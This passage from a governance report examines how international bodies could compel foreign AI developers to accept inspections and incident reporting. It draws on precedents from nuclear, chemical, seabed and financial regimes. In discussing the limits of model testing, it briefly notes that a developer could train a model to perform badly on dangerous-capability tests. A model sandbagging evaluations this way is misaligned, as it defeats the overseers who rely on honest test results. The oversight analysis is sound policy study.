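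The International Criminal Court can try individuals, including citizens of countries that never joined it, if the crime took place in a member state. It can't try companies. During the 1998 negotiations, France proposed giving the court jurisdiction over them, but the proposal failed. The court also has no police. Mongolia, a member state, did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, despite the court's warrant.

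### What the Security Council could do

The UN Security Council can bind states that never agreed to a particular measure. It has 15 members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. Once the Council finds a threat to peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. All UN members must carry out these decisions, even if they conflict with another treaty.

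The Security Council decides for itself what counts as a threat to peace, and in 2014 it decided that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was one. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued in September 2026 that AI gives more people the expertise for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring AI within the Council's remit.

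The Council can even make demands of a group that isn't a state. In 1999 it demanded that the Taliban, who then controlled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden. When the Taliban refused, the Council's sanctions worked through governments, which had to freeze Taliban funds and ground Taliban aircraft.

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on companies. In July 2014 a Council committee put Ocean Maritime Management, a North Korean shipping company, on its sanctions list after one of the company's ships was caught carrying hidden weapons from Cuba. States had to freeze the company's assets, but it renamed most of its ships and kept operating.

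An AI developer on a sanctions list would find it much harder to hide, because it needs banks, chips and paying customers. But freezing its assets would not in itself produce incident logs, so the Council would have to offer to lift the sanctions in return for them. Meanwhile, hospitals and businesses that depended on the developer would suffer. The developer could also sue. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled European measures freezing the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN list, because he had not had a fair chance to answer the evidence.

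Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted in 2004, is probably a better model. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to make its developers report incidents and admit inspectors. States would not need to ratify a treaty, but they could still pass weak laws or fail to enforce them.

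Any such decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States can therefore protect OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, and China can protect DeepSeek and Alibaba. Britain could also protect Google DeepMind, and France could protect Mistral, so nearly every frontier developer is based in a country with a veto. A permanent member must abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party, but not from votes under Chapter VII.

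The Security Council could more easily act against a criminal group running a stolen model, since no permanent member would have much reason to protect the group. It could bind the large developers only if the United States and China both accepted the same rules for their own companies.

### The briefing by Altman and Amodei

So far the Council has only talked about AI. It has debated the subject repeatedly and issued statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). The meeting on 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

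France, which held the Council's rotating presidency, called the meeting after the summer's incidents. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) lists four questions for the meeting, including how to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them. Sam Altman spoke in the chamber, and Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, spoke by video. The fourth speaker was Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI.

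All four came by invitation, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported. The Council almost certainly invited them under rule 39 of its provisional rules of procedure, which lets it invite people it considers competent to supply information. The official record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2024), shows that the Council used the same rule to invite Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in December 2024. Rule 39 does not let the Council summon anyone or penalize those who stay away. A permanent member cannot veto an invitation, because the Council treats it as a matter of procedure.

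The companies therefore took part at the lowest level, by attending and making statements. Their chief executives asked for international rules. Amodei wanted a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, stronger verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*.

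OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach, which Australia's prime minister disclosed in New York that same day. But people who brief the Council take no oath and have no duty to disclose anything.

Altman visited the UN Security Council but missed an Australian Senate hearing eight days later, and OpenAI complained of short notice for the hearing. His Council visit had been public since the week before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). The Council's prestige may also have encouraged him to attend.

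The meeting produced no international agreement, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told other governments that American representatives would regulate for Americans and added, "You should do the same for your people", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Russia also wanted each state to decide on its own controls, Xinhua reported. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, but that could equally mean national or international law. Of the five permanent members, only Britain and France sounded at all likely to support binding international rules.

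### What the existing AI bodies may require

None of the main international arrangements for AI can give an order to a developer:

| Body | Who takes part | What it may require |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | 40 independent experts | Nothing; it assesses research and publishes reports |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, with companies and others | Nothing; it is a place for discussion |
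| Council of Europe convention on AI | States that ratify it | Laws or other measures, and regular reports, from those states |
| Network of national testing institutes | Institutes or similar offices from nine countries and the EU at its launch | Nothing; members compare methods and run joint tests |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nothing from companies; the governments have agreed to a channel for AI incidents |

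The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes the Dialogue's opening in New York that September, with formal meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Isabella Wilkinson of Chatham House, a British think tank, called the two bodies "a symbolic triumph" but expected them to be "mostly powerless" in practice, according to Radio Rebelde's *Artificial Intelligence Joins UN Agenda as a Global Governance Priority*. She is right about compulsion, but the panel can still be useful. In September it published an account of the Hugging Face attack that governments without their own testing institutes could use.

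The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is a binding treaty. Governments must apply it to public authorities, but for private companies they can either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use, so it may not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a test. The United States signed in 2024, under President Biden, but it is not obliged to carry out the treaty unless it ratifies it.

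The network of institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024. No treaty gives it powers, and each member brings only the access to models that it has through its own national arrangements. When AISI was the only institute outside the United States with access to Mythos, membership of the network did not give the others access.

President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington on 24 September 2026, and the next day the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. The channel is between governments, so its value depends on what each government knows. If OpenAI finds a breach two months late, the US government can't warn China any earlier. Without a federal duty for companies to report incidents, American officials may have little to share.

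### The push for a new institution

On 22 September 2026 Canada, Finland, Norway, Germany, Ireland, South Africa, Turkey and 13 other countries issued a joint statement at the UN. They wanted member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

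The signatories committed only to exploring an idea, and the institution would convene states rather than companies. Verification could eventually involve inspectors in data centres, but the statement doesn't specify who would admit them. None of the seven countries named is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or DeepSeek. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has separately proposed a "technology stability" board.

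Trump told the General Assembly the same day that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. According to Reuters, he said his government would encourage the technology and watch it through the Department of Justice. So he accepted some domestic oversight but refused to put an international body above it.

Uuk notes that the EU has renewed its push for a global pact through the UN, the G20 and the G7 since the American elections in November. Virkkunen argued that incidents like the Hugging Face attack often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

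The election helps the EU less than it may hope. The president negotiates treaties, so Trump would first have to send one to the Senate, where two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it. If all 100 voted, the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republicans to join them. G7 and G20 agreements don't need ratification, but only because they are political promises.

Those promises have also left out much of the world. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the G7 countries had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, while about a hundred countries had joined none. In September 2025, a group that included senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called for a binding agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. In late November 2026, the EU was still trying to persuade the US to discuss global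 rules.

### A treaty among willing states

Twenty countries could make a treaty without the United States or China. The treaty would not by itself bind an American company, but its members could agree to jointly use their powers over markets, local offices and chips.

The invented developer shows why that might work. Opening its model to evaluators costs it an expected €0.5 billion, so no country with a market worth €90 million a year can obtain access alone. Twenty such markets are together worth €1.8 billion a year. Suppose the countries accept one joint evaluation and all exclude any developer that refuses it. Leaving fines aside, the developer complies if it thinks exclusion is more than about 28% likely (0.5 ÷ 1.8). If half the countries drop out, that threshold rises to 56%. The treaty would mainly serve to make the threat believable by stopping members from making separate deals.

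Members could also agree to collect one another's fines, which most courts now refuse to do for foreign regulators. That would put the developer's money in any member country at risk, but not its money in California.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for this kind of agreement and drafted one of their own. Under their treaty, developers above a computing threshold would undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty would give the existing network the authority it lacks, but only over companies that a member state could reach.

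The proposals reviewed disagree about the compute threshold. One sets it at 10²¹ operations, a hundred-thousandth of California's threshold. A single H100 would reach that in 29 days at the rate assumed earlier. A treaty with a threshold that low would cover many university projects, and governments would struggle to enforce it. Higher thresholds would be easier to enforce but would miss small models with dangerous capabilities.

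Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Some assume that officials must show a model is dangerous before restricting it, while others want developers to provide evidence that it is safe. The second approach would spare willing states from having to force a foreign company to talk, because a developer that stayed silent could not sell in their markets. But it would be hard to apply fairly, since testers can't yet certify that a model is safe.

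The home state can still undermine the arrangement. The United States could forbid an American developer from showing its model to the treaty's evaluators, even if the developer wanted the sales. It could also punish the treaty body. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the prosecutor and several judges of the International Criminal Court, which it has never joined, partly over the court's warrants for Israeli leaders.

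A treaty among willing states can't impose a duty on a company in an unwilling one, but it can make refusal expensive. That is probably enough to get documents and answers, and it might be enough to get access to models if the group of states were large and the company's home state did not interfere. Inspectors would still have no right to enter a data centre in Texas or Hangzhou.

A developer could sign a contract giving an international body that right. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a binding agreement with trade unions to have their suppliers independently inspected. The unions later took two companies to arbitration in The Hague, and one settled for $2.3 million. A treaty requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, to enforce most foreign arbitration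 awards. OpenAI and Anthropic have already promised to admit outside evaluators, and they could put that promise into such a contract. Meta could decline to sign, and the US government could still stop any of these companies from admitting inspectors.

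## How have centralised authorities secured participation?

International inspectors visit private chemical plants most weeks of the year, and in the 1990s others could demand entry to almost any building in Iraq. No international body has obtained similar access from an AI developer. Both inspection systems depended on a central authority, a single body that makes or oversees the rules for a subject. Some central authorities have failed badly, including the first national government of the United States.

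### The American Confederation

The Articles of Confederation governed the 13 American states from 1781 to 1789. Congress could assign each state a share of the national budget, called a requisition, but it couldn't tax anybody or punish a state that didn't pay.

In 1781 and 1782, while still at war with Britain, the states paid roughly half of their quotas, according to the magazine *Financial History* (2017). Dougherty's *The History of State Compliance* (2000) explains that after the war they were better able to raise money but less willing to hand it over. The legislatures of New Jersey and Connecticut voted to ignore the requisition of 1785, according to Macmillan's *The Requisition of 1785 and Shays's Rebellion, 1786–1787*.

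In 1786, Congress asked the states for $3.8 million, mostly to pay Dutch creditors. Johnson, in *States Rights?*, says it collected $663. *Financial History* (2015) says it collected 2% of the request, which would be about $76,000. The two sources may count different kinds of payment or stop at different dates, but neither sum was enough to pay Congress's debts.

In *The Federalist 15*, published in December 1787, Alexander Hamilton argued that Congress's requisitions on the states were laws in theory but "mere recommendations" in practice. He reasoned that a law without a penalty is only advice. Courts could punish individuals who broke the law, but forcing a state to obey would take an army and mean war. He concluded that the national government had to make laws that applied directly to individuals. Hamilton also thought that politicians behave worse in a group than alone because they share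 the blame, and that each state's failure to comply gave the others an excuse.

He was campaigning for a new constitution, so he had reason to make the old one look hopeless. Sobel (1999) argues that the states paid Congress at a higher rate than taxpayers paid either the states or, later, the new federal government. In his reply to Sobel, *Defending the Articles of Confederation* (2001), Dougherty treated the sizeable payments as a puzzle, since each state had a reason to let the others pay.

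Self-interest may explain some of the shortfall. Dougherty's *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) examined requests for troops and found, with one important caveat, that states behaved more as Hamilton's side claimed, contributing when the army protected their own interests. Poverty is a weaker explanation, at least for defence, because Cain and Dougherty's *Suppressing Shays' Rebellion* (1999) found that the states had enough resources to fund a national army.

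Congress tried to raise its own revenue through a 5% duty on imports, but every state had to agree. Rhode Island blocked the first proposal and New York blocked the second, Johnson writes. In 1786 Congress considered charging states 10% a year on late payments, according to the Tax Foundation, but a state that ignored the original demand for payment could have ignored the late charge too.

The Constitution let the federal government tax people directly, and customs officers soon collected most of its revenue from importers at the ports. The government still sometimes needed an army to enforce its taxes. When farmers in western Pennsylvania attacked the collectors of a whiskey tax in 1794, President Washington called out nearly 13,000 militiamen. He was pursuing individual rebels and had no need to fight the state of Pennsylvania.

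### Nuclear material

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, representing the United States at the United Nations, proposed an international authority to own or control the world's uranium mines and most dangerous nuclear plants. The idea came from a State Department report that cast doubt on whether inspectors alone could police rival national programmes. If the authority alone could run such plants, anyone else running one would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose they claimed.

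Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first, and it had little reason to trust a body in which the Americans would have most of the votes. In December a UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

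The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has a more modest job. Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let it check that they aren't diverting nuclear material to bombs. These checks, called safeguards, work roughly like this:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and the design of its plants. The company that runs a reactor keeps the accounts, but it normally reports to its own government, which reports to the agency.
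2. On routine inspections, the agency's staff go to agreed points in the declared plants. They compare the accounts with what is there, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left behind.
3. If the agency thinks the government's information is inadequate, it can ask for a special inspection, which may cover places the government never declared. The government has to agree to this, although the agency's board can declare the request urgent.
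4. If the board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the Security Council.

The accounting is simple subtraction:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A large reprocessing plant might separate 8,000 kg a year, so a 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore can't rely on the plant's material accounts alone.

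In 1992 North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and said it had separated the plutonium on one occasion. The IAEA's samples suggested several separations, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

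The board referred the case to the Security Council, which called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea fuel oil and two new reactors if it froze its plutonium programme. The deal probably delayed the bomb, but it was an inducement rather than compulsion. The special inspection never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

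In 1997 the agency drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access at short notice, but countries have to accept it separately. The treaty never put the same duty on the recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France), though they have voluntarily offered some civilian sites for inspection. A similar exemption for AI would leave out nearly every frontier developer.

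### Iraq after 1991

In April 1991, just after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the Security Council passed resolution 687, which required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, then let inspectors destroy or remove them. The Council created a special commission to do this and gave the nuclear part to the IAEA. Inspectors could go anywhere, interview people and take away documents.

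The Council would not lift its ban on Iraqi oil exports until Iraq complied, and American aircraft were still in the region. Iraq still resisted. In June 1991 its soldiers fired warning shots at inspectors who were chasing trucks carrying uranium enrichment equipment. That September they held 44 inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the team wouldn't give back documents on the nuclear programme. Iraq gave way after pressure from the Council. When Iraq restricted the inspectors' flights in January 1993, American missiles hit a former nuclear plant near Baghdad.

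By 1998 the commission had supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. It also exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years. Foreign suppliers' records helped by showing that Iraq had imported tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. An inspector of AI developers could similarly compare a chip maker's sales with a developer's declaration.

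The bargain broke down over what Iraq would get for complying. American officials said in 1997 that sanctions should stay while Saddam Hussein was in power, which gave him less reason to cooperate. Iraq stopped working with the inspectors in 1998, and they left that December, just before American and British bombing began. Newspapers reported weeks later that American intelligence had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraq.

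Iraq readmitted inspectors in November 2002 under threat of invasion, and they carried out more than 700 inspections without finding banned stockpiles. The United States and Britain invaded anyway in March 2003, and American investigators later found no stockpiles either. The inspections had worked better than most people thought, but Iraq couldn't prove that it had nothing left, and the most powerful members of the UN Security Council would not believe the inspectors.

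Sanctions also did great harm to Iraqi civilians, and the United States and China could veto similar ones against themselves.

### Chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is probably the best precedent for admitting inspectors to private companies. Its 193 member states must destroy their chemical weapons and let inspectors check that ordinary factories aren't making new ones. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections.

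The convention applies to companies through each member's national law. A plant that makes or uses certain chemicals above set amounts must report to a national authority, which passes the information to the OPCW in The Hague. The OPCW gives many of these plants five days' notice of an inspection, which can last up to 24 hours. If an American company refuses to let the inspectors in, officials can get a warrant, and the company risks a civil fine of up to $25,000. The obligation therefore applies to the individuals Hamilton had in mind, but it is enforced through national courts.

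Chemical companies helped to design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and firms in several countries hosted trial inspections. The companies wanted rules that would protect their formulas and wouldn't stop production. The American industry later lobbied the Senate to approve the convention, which it did in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

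The convention's trade restrictions also put commercial pressure on both companies and governments to take part. Member countries may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with countries outside the convention, and in 2000 the ban was extended to a second group with more industrial uses. The American trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out.

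In the years before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industrial inspections a year, when roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection. It visits riskier plants more often, but if it had chosen sites at random, each would have had about a 5% chance of a visit in any year and a 39% chance of at least one in ten years. By July 2023, its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes.

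The convention's strongest power is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any site in another member state, declared or not. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever requested one. A government that did would look foolish if inspectors found nothing, and it might face a challenge in return. The threat of inspection may still deter some cheating, but there is no way to tell how much.

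Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later found that its forces had kept using chlorine and sarin. In 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights, a mild penalty.

The United States also made exceptions for itself. Under its 1998 law, the president can refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors can't send samples to laboratories abroad. An American law on AI inspections would very likely contain similar limits, perhaps a ban on taking copies of a model out of the country.

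### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history.

From 1995 governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected cheating. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits wouldn't catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. American drug companies also disliked the proposed routine visits, so the protocol lacked the support that chemical companies had given the Chemical Weapons Convention.

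The American objection was partly self-serving, but the technical problem is real. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same kind of tanks. Someone can also grow a large stock of bacteria from a single vial, so inspectors can't count bacteria in and out as they count plutonium.

### Deep-sea mining

The International Seabed Authority is one of the few international bodies that deal directly with companies. It controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction, under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. A company needs sponsorship from a member state and a contract with the authority. The contract requires the company to report on its work and allow inspectors aboard its ships. For serious breaches, the authority can fine the company or cancel the contract. An international tribunal in Hamburg can hear disputes between the company and the authority.

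The International Seabed Authority has leverage over mining companies because it controls legal title to seabed minerals. A company that wants to spend billions of dollars on mining needs buyers and lenders to accept that it owns what it brings up, and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea bars its members from recognising mining rights obtained outside it. But the United States never joined the convention. President Reagan's government rejected the mining rules in 1982, and although they were rewritten in 1994, the Senate still hasn't approved the convention.

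The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, held exploration contracts through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored. It wanted to collect metal-rich lumps from the Pacific floor, but the authority was years late in agreeing rules for commercial mining. On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under a 1980 American law. Five days later the company's American subsidiary applied for a permit.

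The authority's head protested, and in July 2025 its council ordered an inquiry into whether contractors were meeting their obligations. The Metals Company pursued its application anyway, and in January 2026, when the American agency in charge let companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together, it filed a larger one covering about 65,000 square kilometres.

The authority could cancel the contracts, but that would matter much less to a company with an American alternative. The authority's members have more leverage over the company's partners. Allseas, which supplied the mining ship, is based in Switzerland, a member of the convention. Swiss officials could make the project difficult, and buyers in other member countries might hesitate to take the metal.

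An AI developer that had signed an inspection contract could leave in much the same way if its home state offered to protect it.

### What made the difference

Central authorities got the most cooperation from participants who wanted something that the authority or its members could withhold. Chemical companies wanted export sales, and Iraq wanted to sell oil and avoid being bombed. The Confederation Congress had nothing comparable to withhold after the war, and North Korea had so little foreign trade that it could refuse without losing much. The Metals Company needed the seabed authority's contracts until it had a chance of getting a permit elsewhere.

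None of these bodies forced a great power to do anything important against its will. The chemical inspections come closest to an exception, since American companies do admit foreign inspectors, but only because the Senate agreed and Congress passed a law. Finding violations was also easier than stopping them. The IAEA caught North Korea within a year of its first inspections there but had no way to seize the plutonium.

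For AI, the chemical model looks the most promising for companies whose governments are willing. It puts competitors under the same duty, limits what inspectors can take away and disadvantages those that stay out. But AI inspectors would be examining something very different from what chemical inspectors examine.

### A factory, a mine and a model

| | Chemical or nuclear plant | Seabed mine | AI model |
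|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors can measure | Materials, equipment and waste | Ships, minerals and damage to the seabed | Chips and electricity; behaviour in tests |
| How easily the owner can hide or move it | Slowly, and often with traces | A ship can move, but the deposit can't | Copying takes minutes or hours and leaves the original unchanged |
| What a clean inspection shows | No sign of diversion at that site | The operator followed its plan while inspectors were there | The model did nothing alarming in those tests |

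Training a frontier model is the part of AI development most like running a nuclear plant. Belfield projected in 2024 that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Inspectors could account for chips as they do for plutonium, by subtracting the amount they find from the amount on record. There would be less measurement error because chips can be counted individually.

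Belfield describes a proposed check on what the chips are doing, since counting them wouldn't show this. An auditor sends coded challenges to random chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use without seeing the developer's work.

The finished model is more like the vial of bacteria. It can fit on a few disks, and someone who steals a copy needs far fewer chips to run it than the developer needed to train it. Inspectors can seal a reactor and check the seal a month later, but if they seal one copy of a model, they learn nothing about any other copies.

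Testing a model is also less reliable than testing a chemical sample. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a test's wording can greatly change the result, and that nobody can anticipate every way a model might cause harm. They cite the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but one which passes isn't necessarily dangerous. A model may be able to answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. A failed test is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could, and a developer that wanted to cheat could train it to do badly.

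Models also change much faster than factories. At the OPCW's average rate, inspectors would visit a given plant about once in 20 years, whereas a frontier developer may release several models in a single year. An AI inspectorate would need inspectors inside the company, or at least a permanent connection to its systems, and developers have much more to fear from that than from a 24-hour visit.

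## How have decentralised arrangements reached outsiders?

In 1358 merchants from northern Germany stopped trading with Bruges, then the main market of northern Europe. They had no legal power over the city, yet by the summer of 1360 it had accepted almost all of their demands. Banks, ports and governments have since put similar pressure on outsiders, mostly to make them obey rules but sometimes to make them admit inspectors. State D is in much the same position as those merchants when its only leverage over a foreign AI developer is the power to withhold customers.

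### Merchant guilds and the boycotts of Bruges

A medieval merchant abroad relied on the local ruler to protect him from thieves, mobs and the ruler's own officials. Around 1241, in Boston, England, a Flemish merchant complained that an Englishman hadn't repaid a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, put the lender and five others in the stocks, and took the silver cups from their table.

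In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994), Greif, Milgrom and Weingast argued that merchant guilds made rulers' promises of protection believable. Greif's later chapter, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, sets out the model in full, starting with why a cheated merchant couldn't protect himself by refusing to come back.

Take an invented city where x merchants bring trade worth 200x − 0.1x² marks a year. Trade peaks at 100,000 marks with 1,000 merchants, or 100 marks each. The city taxes trade at 10% and spends 5% on protecting it. If it stops protecting one merchant, it saves 5 marks. He leaves, but the other 999 do nearly as much trade as before. Even if nine friends leave with him, trade falls by only 10 marks a year and the city's net income by half a mark. If the city values each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, its total future loss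 is:

0.5 × (0.9 ÷ 0.1) = 4.5 marks

The city has saved 5 marks, so cheating pays. If all 1,000 merchants leave, it loses 5,000 marks a year, worth 45,000 by the same calculation. So the merchants need somebody to tell all of them about the abuse and call a boycott.

Merchants also need to stop each other from breaking a boycott. If only 100 merchants kept trading with the invented city, each would add about 180 marks of trade a year. The city would therefore treat them well, which makes breaking the boycott tempting. Many guilds controlled retail trade in their home towns and could expel members who disobeyed. In 1343, while Genoa was boycotting Tabriz in Persia, a Genoese merchant fell ill on his way to China and went home through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's overseas trade board, which acquitted the son because he had carried no goods.

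Economists disagree about whether guilds needed to punish members who broke a boycott. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) reworked the model and concluded that guilds didn't need to, but did have to limit their membership.

German merchants boycotted Bruges three times between 1280 and 1360. The first time, they moved to nearby Aardenburg with most of the other foreign traders and returned two years later under a new agreement. Bruges then treated the Italians and Spaniards properly but ignored its promises to the Germans, whose local association had no control over merchants back in Germany.

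The German towns gradually learned to discipline one another. When Bremen refused to join a boycott of Norway in 1284, the other towns shut its merchants out of every German trading post abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges by themselves, and this time the city kept the agreement that followed. By 1358 their league of trading towns, the Hanse, had a common assembly called the Diet, which threatened to permanently exclude any town or merchant that traded with Bruges. Cologne refused the privileges that Bruges offered it, but Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted them. Grain ran short in Bruges before the Flemings gave way, according to Museumsfernsehen's *Proclamation of the Trade Boycott of Flanders*.

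In *Social Capital and Collusion*, Dessí and Ogilvie reject much of this account. They point out that most guilds were local bodies that paid rulers for a monopoly at home. Most large trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, so one guild's boycott gave its rivals more business. When the Pisans stopped trading with Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians carried on. Some guilds relied on force instead, as when Genoa's fleet attacked Ceuta in 1231 after the ruler confiscated its merchants' goods. Smugglers also weakened the 1358 boycott, and Flemish rulers later rewarded Kampen and Nuremberg for breaking it.

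These objections seriously weaken the claim that guilds arose to make trade safe. They are less of a problem for the claim that a coordinated boycott can work, since Bruges gave in even though some trade continued. But a group strong enough to demand fair treatment can also demand a monopoly, and the Hanse's later disputes were mostly about privileges.

### Money laundering and the grey list

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set rules against money laundering. It has about 40 members, and its rules are not set out in a treaty. In June 2000 it published a blacklist of 15 uncooperative jurisdictions, including Russia, Israel, Liechtenstein and Nauru. It eventually named 23, none of which was a member when listed. FATF asked its members to make their banks take extra care in dealings with all of them, and called for tougher measures against a few.

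By October 2006 all 23 places had done enough to come off the list, a good record for a body with no legal power over any of them. Nauru, a Pacific island of some 10,000 people, had licensed about 400 banks that existed only on paper, and it abolished them. Evidence that the listed places lost money is harder to find. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) cites a study of 38 tax havens between 2000 and 2007 that found little systematic effect on bank flows. Fear of the list may have influenced these governments more than any losses it caused.

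Today the process works roughly like this:

1. Experts from other countries read the country's laws, visit it, question officials and banks, and rate both the rules and the results.
2. A country with poor ratings usually gets a year or more to improve.
3. If serious gaps remain, the country agrees to an action plan with deadlines and goes on the "grey list". FATF (2026) added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February.
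4. When it has finished the plan, assessors visit again and FATF removes it. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco came off in October 2026.
5. A country that makes too little progress risks the blacklist, which now contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Banks then impose the penalty. American law requires banks to consider a foreign bank's home country when they handle payments for it. A bank in New York may therefore ask a bank in a grey-listed country for more documents, delay its payments or close its account, because it fears its own regulator. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that grey-listing doesn't oblige American banks to make extra checks on every customer with links to the country.

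In an IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold tried to measure how grey-listing affects capital inflows. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017, and their main estimate covered 81 countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed. Investors might have left those countries for other reasons, such as a recession or higher American interest rates, so Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 possible control variables. That was far too many for an ordinary regression, so they narrowed them down with lasso, a machine-learning method that drops variables that add little to a prediction. They used it once to select the variables that best predicted capital inflows and again to select those that best predicted grey-listing, then included both sets in an ordinary regression.

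Capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP around the time of listing (95% confidence interval about 4.6% to 10.5%). This estimate covers three quarters on either side of the announcement. With one quarter on either side, it drops to 4.8%.

The main figure looks high. During the global financial crisis, only about a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in the data had a quarterly fall larger than this. Grey-listing accounts for 0.7% of the observations. Lasso also can't control for unmeasured factors, such as a corruption scandal that scared off both investors and evaluators.

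Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, found a smaller fall, of 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared flows just before and just after publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, their main estimate implies a quarterly loss of $325 million to $650 million, compared with $1.9 billion in the IMF paper. Either loss is large enough to concern a finance minister. Countries recovered only 40 to 70% of the loss after leaving the list, so the threat of listing is probably more useful than listing itself.

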